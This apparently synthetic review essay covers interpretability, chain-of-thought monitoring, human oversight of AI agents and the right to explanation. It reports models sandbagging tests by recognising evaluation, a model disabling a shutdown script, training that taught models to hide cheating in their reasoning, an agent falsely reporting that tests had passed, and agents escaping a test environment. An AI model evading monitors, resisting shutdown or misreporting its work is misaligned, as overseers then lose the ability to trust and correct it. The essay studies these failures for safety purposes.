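Amodei argues that developers need to understand powerful models before they can be confident in them. Training could produce an unintended tendency to deceive, and a deceptive model would behave well when tested, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of honesty. He wants an "MRI for AI" that would reveal deception, a drive for power and other faults however the model behaves. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei expected a dependable scan within five to ten years but thought that extremely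 capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

Understanding is mainly a means to safety in this argument, but one that Amodei thinks testing can't replace.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that such understanding is possible. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's learned numbers fill terabytes. If a paragraph could explain its behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have made the model far smaller. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

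This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation that a person could hold in mind, but it is a weaker argument against expecting answers to narrower questions. An auditor who asks whether a model can tell a test from real use may get a correct and useful answer that leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that research on model internals has a poor track record. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so the maps can't have shown much about what the model had learned. Researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how a model called Chinchilla did one task, and their account held up less well after a slight change in the task's format. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns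 have been "roughly nonexistent" and that developers should plan on the assumption that this kind of research will fail.

They still want developers to look inside models. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and identifying, strengthening or suppressing them, without first explaining the individual parts. They disagree with Amodei about the scale at which to study a model, and about whether developers must explain the mechanism before they can control the model.

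Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now starts from a safety goal and chooses a task measurable on today's models as a proxy for that goal. The team accepts any method that does well on the task, and tries simple ones first. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but judged them largely by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations and learned little about whether they were useful. It still considers them good for finding things nobody thought to look for.

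The pragmatic approach is easier to defend for most faults than for hidden goals, the fault that worries Amodei most, because a proxy task needs a known answer. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether a method finds it, but nobody knows whether the same method would find a goal that arose by itself in a more capable model. Amodei's approach has the same problem, because a brain scan also has to be checked against known cases before anyone should trust a clean result.

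The evidence by late 2026 did not prove either side right. After AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI that July, outside investigators worked from the agents' written transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the model's internals. Tools for doing so were evidently not yet part of such investigations, a year before Anthropic's target date. But Amodei had warned about having to depend on what a system wrote.

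### What explanations have added to audits

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested auditing with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

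Amodei describes the exercise in general terms and says that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. The result favours giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Since only one team lacked access, luck or skill may also have mattered. Auditors may also fail to use much of the evidence in a model's internals, as happened in the simulated audit by Guo and colleagues.

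The clearest practical example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (conduct that goes against what the developers intended) had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

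The 8% shows that the zero was misleading, which a release decision needed to take into account. It is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour and steering changes the model. The researchers found this without a full account of the model and, as Nanda emphasises, simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. Amodei can still point out that testing behaviour alone had given a false result and that looking inside the model corrected it.

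Developers have also begun to report how far their models' reasoning traces can be trusted, using system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI committed to reporting how well a model can reshape its written reasoning on request. A model that is bad at this is less able to hide its reasoning on purpose, though its traces may be uninformative for other reasons. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. The industry's Frontier Model Forum, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), calls for standard tests of this kind, with results in model cards where appropriate. Good results don't make a model safe, but if the tests show that a model can hide its reasoning, a clean set of traces should count for less.

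### Finding the cause of a failure

A developer can restore an earlier version of a model that has begun to misbehave without knowing the cause, just as a hospital can suspend a haemorrhage tool without knowing why it fails. Knowing a system's patterns of behaviour is enough when people can recognise the affected cases in advance and can manage without the system in those cases.

The right targeted repair depends on what caused the behaviour, and one pattern of behaviour can have several causes. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The model was solving mathematics problems and had been told that the computer would shut down before it could finish. Its reasoning traces suggested that it was confused by two instructions that it could not follow together. When the researchers changed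 the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time. If it had been protecting itself, it might have needed retraining instead.

The researchers formed a hypothesis about the cause from the trace, and an ordinary behavioural test supported it. They did not need to analyse the model's activations. Without the hypothesis, they would not have known which change to test.

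Knowing the cause also matters when a repair could hide the fault instead of removing it. If a developer penalises every case of cheating that a monitor catches, the model may stop cheating, or it may cheat in ways that the monitor misses. The number of alarms falls either way, so the developer needs tests or evidence that played no part in the repair to tell which has happened. Even Wood, who sees little use for explanations during a battle, accepts that engineers need them for troubleshooting.

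### Why traces should not be trained to look good

A reasoning trace is useful as evidence partly because the model isn't rewarded for how the trace looks. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on the final answer, training pushes the trace to help produce that answer but doesn't directly push it to look harmless. The trace may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

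Suppose the developer now penalises traces that mention cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models penalised for bad reasoning learned to cheat with harmless-looking traces.

Wen and colleagues (2024) found a related problem when they trained language models to give answers that people would approve of on reading questions and programming tasks. The models got better at convincing evaluators who had little time, but no better at the tasks, and the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. The experiment studied answers and the arguments for them, not private reasoning traces, but the incentive is the same. Zhu and colleagues later found, similarly, that training on people's preferences can make wrong answers harder to spot.

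The pressure can also be indirect. The same model writes both the trace and the answer, so training it to give answers that look good may change how it writes traces. A visible trace may also influence how people rate the answer. Even if developers use traces only to find and fix faulty training environments, doing so over many training runs could favour models whose traces reveal less.

This creates a conflict between explaining a system to its users and auditing it. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing traces to users because, although users could report problems, their reactions would also pressure developers to make the traces look safe. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the raw trace as the least helpful explanation. A developer who trained a model to produce traces that users rate more highly might please them but destroy evidence that its own auditors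 need. A separate explanation written for users would avoid some of this pressure.

Developers have struggled to follow the rule. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the error also affected two earlier models, and that a separate error had exposed a much smaller share of traces in one of them. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, praised OpenAI for seeming to avoid the problem. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

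People could have found the causes of these failures without examining any model. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system receives. If 8% contain traces and the inspector recognises them, the chance of missing them all is about 0.02%. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. For errors this rare, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

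OpenAI's investigation found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. It considers large and general damage unlikely, and says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. But it describes a kind of damage that OpenAI's measurements could have missed. Suppose that 0.1% of the affected traces mentioned a goal of gaining power and that the grader marked them down. The affected grader scored about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, so only about 15 attempts in a million would have been marked down for mentioning the goal. The model could have learned to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning and its overall score stayed the same.

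In that scenario, a monitor might still catch the model planning a harmful act, because the model would still need to reason about how to carry it out. But the developer would lose an early statement of the model's goal. Accidental training on traces could therefore harm decisions about whether to trust or retrain a model more than it harms the monitoring that stops particular actions. An organisation interested only in control might not notice the loss, but it would then be relying on that monitoring without knowing how much harmful behaviour it has to stop.

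### Rewarding information instead of appearance

Leaving traces alone may not be enough, since they can become less useful even if nobody tries to improve how they look. For example, developers may reward short traces to save money, and the model may leave out steps that a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training models to write traces that reveal more about what the models will do. Their method doesn't use a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't reward the model for satisfying or evading a particular monitor.

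For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an answer. The method then compares how likely an answer is after its own trace with how likely it is on average across all the traces for that prompt:

*score = log P(answer | prompt, own trace) − log [average P(answer | prompt, trace)]*

Suppose there are four traces, and an answer has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% after each of the others. The average is 35%, and the score is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83, before the method divides it by the length of the answer. If a trace is so vague that the answer is equally likely after any of the four, the score is zero.

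Anwar and colleagues focus training on the least informative traces. They also penalise the model for changing which answers follow a given trace, because it could otherwise raise its score by developing a private code.

One experiment started with a model whose programs passed the visible tests but usually failed hidden ones, and whose traces concealed this. The model cheated this way 86.3% of the time, and a monitor reading the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated 26.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cases. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When a model was trained simply to write traces of about the same length, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating, so extra length does not explain the improvement. The monitor is still a weak safeguard, because it missed more than six in ten of the remaining cases.

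The method worked better on a model that had learned to hide product defects from customers. After the training, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%.

In both experiments, the training changed the models' behavior as well as what their traces revealed. When the researchers swapped traces between versions of the programming model, they found that most of the improvement in its code came from different written reasoning, which the original version could already turn into correct programs. The change in behavior is a welcome repair, but it complicates auditing because the more readable model is no longer quite the one that caused concern, and auditors may learn little from its traces about why the original cheated.

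Anwar and colleagues also compared how well traces and activations predict whether a small model will respond safely to a harmful request. A language model made its prediction from the request and an unfinished trace, while a probe used the small model's activations at the end of the same text. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each method, which weights safe and unsafe responses equally, so guessing would score 50%.

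| Set of harmful requests | Trace reader, before training | Trace reader, after training | Probe, before training | Probe, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The probe did better every time, which suggests that the activations contained usable information that the trace reader did not get from the text. But researchers have to train a probe on labelled examples of what they want to predict, whereas a person or a language model can read a trace and notice a problem that nobody listed. A probe also outputs only a prediction, which may be enough to block a response but gives an engineer little idea of what to repair.

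Given these results, Korbak and colleagues' warning still holds, but more narrowly. Rewarding a trace for looking acceptable destroys evidence, but rewarding it for being informative may preserve some. It is not yet known whether the gains last through further training or against a model that tries to evade monitoring. A trace can also be informative about the answer but wrong about how to reach it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the accuracy of models with swapped traces collapsed only on large mathematics problems. On smaller ones, a monitor could have read a wrong derivation followed by a right answer.

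### Models that need to write less

Traces may lose value even if every developer trains them carefully. The argument from necessity depends on what models can't do without writing, and that is changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without a written trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control what its trace reveals. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

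This is difficult to avoid because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring traces. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute also reports that its pre-release tests show several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

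The change affects some uses of traces more than others. A trace that reveals a plan to cheat is still a good reason to investigate, whether or not the model needed to write it. An argument for releasing a model that relies on the absence of such traces gets weaker with every task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, so developers would have to repeat the tests of unwritten reasoning for each new model. Outsiders can't easily check whether they have done so, since the relevant details of a model's design are often secret. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. This would help regulators and customers judge how much to rely on a clean trace, though it would not explain any particular decision a model makes.

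## Can people oversee AI agents without an explanation of every step?

Tests before release cannot cover everything a model may do once it has tools. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages, and chooses many of its own steps. Its overseer, often the user who gave it the task, has to judge a long series of actions instead of one output, and the agent usually acts faster than anyone can read.

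Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look acceptable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Writing a report, uploading it and trying another route after an error are all routine. An overseer could see the problem only by connecting the last step with the report's contents. An automated check blocked the attempt to publish.

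### The time it takes to read everything

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions in which developers used programming agents. The median session had 59 actions. If each action came with a 100-word explanation, and an overseer read 240 words a minute and took ten seconds to decide whether the action was acceptable, reviewing each action would take 35 seconds and reviewing a median session about 34 minutes. Ten such sessions a day would take 5.7 hours, without any time to check whether the explanations are true. With 50-word explanations, they would still take 3.7 hours.

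Few of these actions are hard to undo. About 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a share of 0.8% for agents that customers run on its models, counting actions such as emailing a customer. At the higher rate, ten sessions would contain about five irreversible actions, and the overseer could read and judge the explanations for those in three minutes.

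Watching the agent live is not a good substitute for reading. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants closely watched an agent work in a web browser, but many still missed quick actions such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

### How people respond to approval requests

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which was never run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the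 testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Human approval of every action seems to add little to such a classifier. People might do better if they saw only the few requests the classifier flagged as doubtful, but the study did not test this.

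Asking people to set rules in advance may not help either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote themselves blocked fewer excessive actions than approving each action or leaving the review to a model did. People had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions while the agent was running. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their own interviews and survey of software practitioners that permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

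Experienced users are less likely to approve each action manually. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages). Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how much harm users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

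It is unclear whether fuller explanations would change these habits, because Anthropic doesn't compare requests that have fuller explanations with requests that don't. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan includes more about what the agent intends, but it also covers many actions at once, and users may reject it because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

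### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to pursue their own goals, approve actions, check results and anticipate side effects while reading a dense stream of text. Under that load, they fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting text because it is fluent. Over time they also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill to recognise mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases that need a human.

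Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could feed back into training. If developers count approvals as a sign of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people will approve.

The fall in refusals during Anthropic's test sessions fits the claim about fatigue. The feedback loop is a prediction, but a reasonable one, because language models trained on human approval have already learned to convince evaluators of wrong answers. Most of the evidence on lost skill comes from people who use AI to do a task rather than people whose job is to oversee AI.

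Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers build interfaces that make people think when it matters. An overseer might record their own view before seeing the agent's, or have to state what evidence would change their mind. The agent could present all the related changes together after finishing a unit of work, while automated checks handle whatever needs no judgement. They propose that organisations provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise regularly without AI, and end productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the output, which is hard to arrange when the overseer is the user.

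Some of these measures have more support than others. Recording their own view first did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI. Planting known errors in an agent's output is more promising because it tests directly whether overseers are still catching mistakes, without relying on their own sense of how alert they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users could describe lapses in their oversight but might not recognise one as it happened. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

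They argue that explanations are necessary but not enough, so better ones would not solve the problem. Reading explanations takes attention, which declines over long sessions, and an explanation can itself make people trust an agent too much. This is a strong argument against explaining everything, but a weaker one against giving a few explanations when the overseer is alert and has a real decision to make.

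### Four ways to ration explanations

Experienced users already limit how closely they oversee agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, they treated passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. A designer can offer explanations at several points, and each choice misses different errors.

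| What the overseer gets | What they can still catch | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to approve | A misunderstood goal or an unwanted method | Wrong details in a step, later departures from the plan |
| Reasons for irreversible or unusual actions only | A deletion, payment or message that does not fit the task | Errors made up of ordinary steps, risky actions that the filter lets through |
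| A summary afterwards | A result that is plainly not what they asked for | Actions the agent left out, false claims of success |
| A log they can search | The cause and extent of a problem they already suspect | Problems they do not think to look for, things the agent failed to do |

Plans are short, so they are easy to read but leave much unspecified. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the median plan had six steps, and agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when agents had left the plan, so these departures were not a sign of bad work. But approving a plan does not mean approving what the agent does instead. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a high-level plan also cannot reveal low-level errors, such as running the right command on the wrong file.

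Limiting explanations to consequential actions saves the most time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk browsing and checking it later, and requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

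This approach depends on recognising which actions are consequential. A command that discards changes to a program destroys work only if the developer has not saved everything, so Anthropic's classifier now checks for unsaved work before it decides. The explanation may also be part of an attack. The Singapore document cites Google DeepMind work on how attackers could use harmless-looking summaries to get past human reviewers.

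An agent can reach a wrong result through ordinary steps that don't trigger a request for approval. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that asked for approval before irreversible actions. In their first study, 12 people had it calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed. A rule requiring the agent to point out its guesses would cover errors like this one, and participants in a later study praised a display that listed the agent's assumptions.

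Summaries are convenient, but the agent writes them itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the average final report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Any useful summary leaves out most actions, but some reports also contained unsupported claims. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. Reports were almost as complete in sessions that developers later had to correct as in other sessions, so an incomplete report is only a weak sign of problems.

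A log recorded by the surrounding software doesn't have this weakness, but it is tedious to use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that raw logs list events in order and leave users to reconstruct the context and find the failures. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three displays of an agent's work with 12 people. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable.

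The researchers then linked the checklist to the full log and tested it on 12 new people, who also judged answers with the original display. This is the most direct evidence here on whether more explanation improves oversight of agents, and it is discouraging. With the new display, people who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271. But overall accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%), and participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The sample is small, and the researchers wrote the checklists by hand, so an automatic version might do worse.

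People can oversee an agent without an explanation of every step, but only if they or someone else can still undo the steps they don't read. A reasonable arrangement would combine a plan, an automated check on each action, reasons for the few actions that cannot be reversed, and an independent log for investigating whatever goes wrong, though the log is of little use if the damage is already permanent when someone reads it.

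### Does relying on AI erode the skill to oversee it?

All of these arrangements need an overseer who can recognise a bad plan or faulty code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, all skills a person needs to check an agent's code. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

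Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Some people asked only conceptual questions, some asked for explanations along with the code, and some had the AI write the code and then worked to understand it. Average quiz scores for these three patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left most of the coding or debugging to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%.

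Asking for explanations may therefore protect learning, but the study cannot show that it does. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who want to know why something works may learn more anyway. The 26 AI users were spread over six patterns, so each average comes from only a few people. These participants also asked for their explanations, so explanations that an agent attaches to every action might not have the same effect on someone who scrolls past them.

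The study also measured whether people gained a new skill, not whether experts lost an old one, and other evidence has the same limit. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and they asked more often when help cost less. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and distinguished those who use AI instead of practising from those who use it to support practice. Both groups can produce the same work with AI but differ in skill without it. An organisation that judges its overseers by their assisted work could easily miss this difference.

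People may also learn from supervising an AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor and approved most of its messages. Three of the tutors said the work had helped them develop professionally. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled studies can measure learning but are small, while data from widespread use do not show what people can do unaided. Regular practice without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would let an organisation find out what its own staff can do unaided.

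### Monotony and motivation

Skilled overseers also need a reason to keep paying attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for errors there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. This required understanding the AI's general strengths and weaknesses more than its reasons for each grade.

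*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. For three months, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The assistant only talked to students, but people will probably also oversee agents by reviewing large numbers of logs after the fact.

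The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", and they discussed the task less and less in their weekly meetings. They were most concerned that they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. It had changed very little, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students. The researchers used the feedback once, in the ninth week, to revise the assistant's instructions.

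At the same time, the tutors got a new interface that let them choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, receive comments on their feedback and send messages to students. They valued the choice of conversations and the contact with colleagues, and seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher. But they still did not know whether their work mattered. Some also wanted to understand the AI better, and one thought this was necessary to intervene effectively.

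Eight tutors on one course cannot represent overseers in general, and the researchers introduced all the changes together, so the ratings do not show which one helped. Still, Faas and colleagues argue convincingly that no interface can compensate when an overseer's intervention does not affect what the system does next. These tutors had plenty to read about the assistant's behaviour but almost no control over it, and a fuller explanation of each reply would not have given them more control.

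## What do people affected by AI decisions need, and what does the law require?

Unlike an overseer, someone who has been refused a loan, a job or a benefit usually has only a letter, and can't monitor the AI system behind the decision or switch it off. Ranking explanations by how much they add to an overseer's control therefore leaves these people out. Several philosophers argue that they still have a claim to an explanation, and European law partly supports this view.

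### Arguments that do not depend on oversight

Buijsman argues that explanations can improve outcomes, and also collects arguments for giving explanations even if they don't. Most of these arguments rest on the idea that a procedure is fair only if people can speak for themselves and know that the decision-maker has considered their interests.

Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's own interests to institutions that apply rules to one's life. This includes planning ahead, as when people who know how lenders assess them pay off a credit card before applying for a mortgage. It also includes holding someone to account afterwards for a mistake or unfair treatment. Vaassen (2022) makes a similar argument from personal autonomy. To shape their lives by their own goals, people have to know how their choices affect what others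 decide about them, and an opaque system hides this.

Lazar (2024) focuses more on whether power is legitimate than on what individuals can do with an explanation. AI systems give some people new power over others, and in a democracy those who hold such power need the authority to use it and must follow proper procedures. Explanations help the people subject to that power keep it in check. On this view, unexplained power isn't legitimate even if the system always serves the common good.

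If any of these arguments succeeds, explanation is valuable as more than a means to control over AI. For Vredenburgh and Vaassen it is still a means, but to an applicant's power over their own life. It is less clear how much explanation the arguments justify. Someone who learns that they were refused because of their age can't use that to plan. A benefits office that told every claimant exactly what triggers a fraud check would also help fraudsters. Lazar's argument covers the age case, since an applicant can judge whether age is an acceptable reason even if they can't change it. But an explanation to a court or a parliament might be enough to keep power in check, so his argument doesn't by itself show that every applicant should get one.

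Human decision-makers often explain their decisions badly too, as London points out about doctors. But an applicant can question the official who refused them, and an appeal body can test whether the stated reason justifies the refusal, even if it wasn't the official's actual reason at the time.

### One refused application

Suppose a housing office uses an opaque model to predict applicants' income for the coming year. The office refuses rent support to a freelance translator because the model predicts that she will earn too much. Every figure in her file is correct, but the model wrongly treated a single large payment she received for a book last year as regular income.

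The office publishes the model's purpose, the data it uses and the results of an audit, which found that 5% of all refusals and 12% of refusals of freelancers were wrong. The translator can use these figures to argue that the office shouldn't use the model for freelancers, but they don't help her much in her own appeal. Every other refused freelancer can cite the same 12%, and 88% of them do earn too much, so the office can accept the audit and still uphold each refusal. She has to show that her refusal was wrong, and to do that she needs to know that the payment caused it.

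Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) and an earlier paper by Buijsman (2024) propose publishing this kind of information and more, so that people know a system's goals, how developers turned these into technical specifications, how well the system meets them, what biases it has, and how well oversight and appeals work. None of this requires explaining the model's inner workings. This information gives people grounds to protest against a system that works against their interests, and some help with planning. Buijsman now accepts that the information is not enough for challenging individual decisions, because a system can be acceptable overall and still be wrong about one person.

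People can contest an AI decision on several grounds without knowing the system's reasons. Ploug and Holm (2020) list the data, possible bias, the system's performance and its role in the decision. If the office had recorded the wrong income, for example, the translator could demand a correction. But someone who accepts all the facts may still dispute the conclusion drawn from them, and to do that they need to know the reasoning.

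The translator may still need reasons even if a person decides her case afresh. An official who had not seen the prediction might read the whole file and notice that the payment was for a single book. This form of control would often work without an explanation. But the file might not show what the payment was for, and the translator would not think to mention it unless she knew that it mattered.

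Henin and Le Métayer (2021) suggest another solution, in which applicants propose a different rule for separating acceptances from refusals and test it against the system's own rule. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's current dividing line is, so it is hard to say how the new rule differs or why it is better.

A counterfactual explanation avoids much of this difficulty. The office can run the model again without the book payment. If the result changes, the translator has a ground for appeal, without anyone having to understand the model. This is possible whenever a system uses a limited number of readable inputs. But many changes might reverse a refusal, and the office chooses which one to mention. It could tell the translator that she would have qualified with two more children, which may be true but doesn't help her.

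The reasons for a single decision can also reveal a fault in the whole system. Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. A clear explanation of the calculation would have given each recipient an objection that applied to thousands of others.

### When nobody can say why an error occurred

Suppose the translator wins her appeal. The office can pay what it owes her without knowing why the model was wrong, but it is harder to decide who has to make changes and what those changes should be. The developer may have trained the model on data from people with regular salaries, the office may have used the model for applicants it did not suit, or an official may have ignored a note in the file. Without an explanation, each can blame the others or the model.

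Philosophers disagree about whether such cases leave a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is responsible for the harm. Buijsman argues that even if someone is clearly responsible, opacity makes it harder to give reasons after the fact, which is a part of accountability meant to keep the same mistake from happening again. Engineers can sometimes work out a cause from the pattern of errors. But they need many known errors to see a pattern, and people who don't know that an AI system was involved have little reason to report an error.

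In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. If they also can't explain an error in a system they bought, they have little evidence to show that the system's maker should be liable.

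### Overseers and affected people in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for overseers and for affected people. Most of these rules concern *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists one group of these systems, including those for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Another group is regulated products, such as many medical devices, and their safety components.

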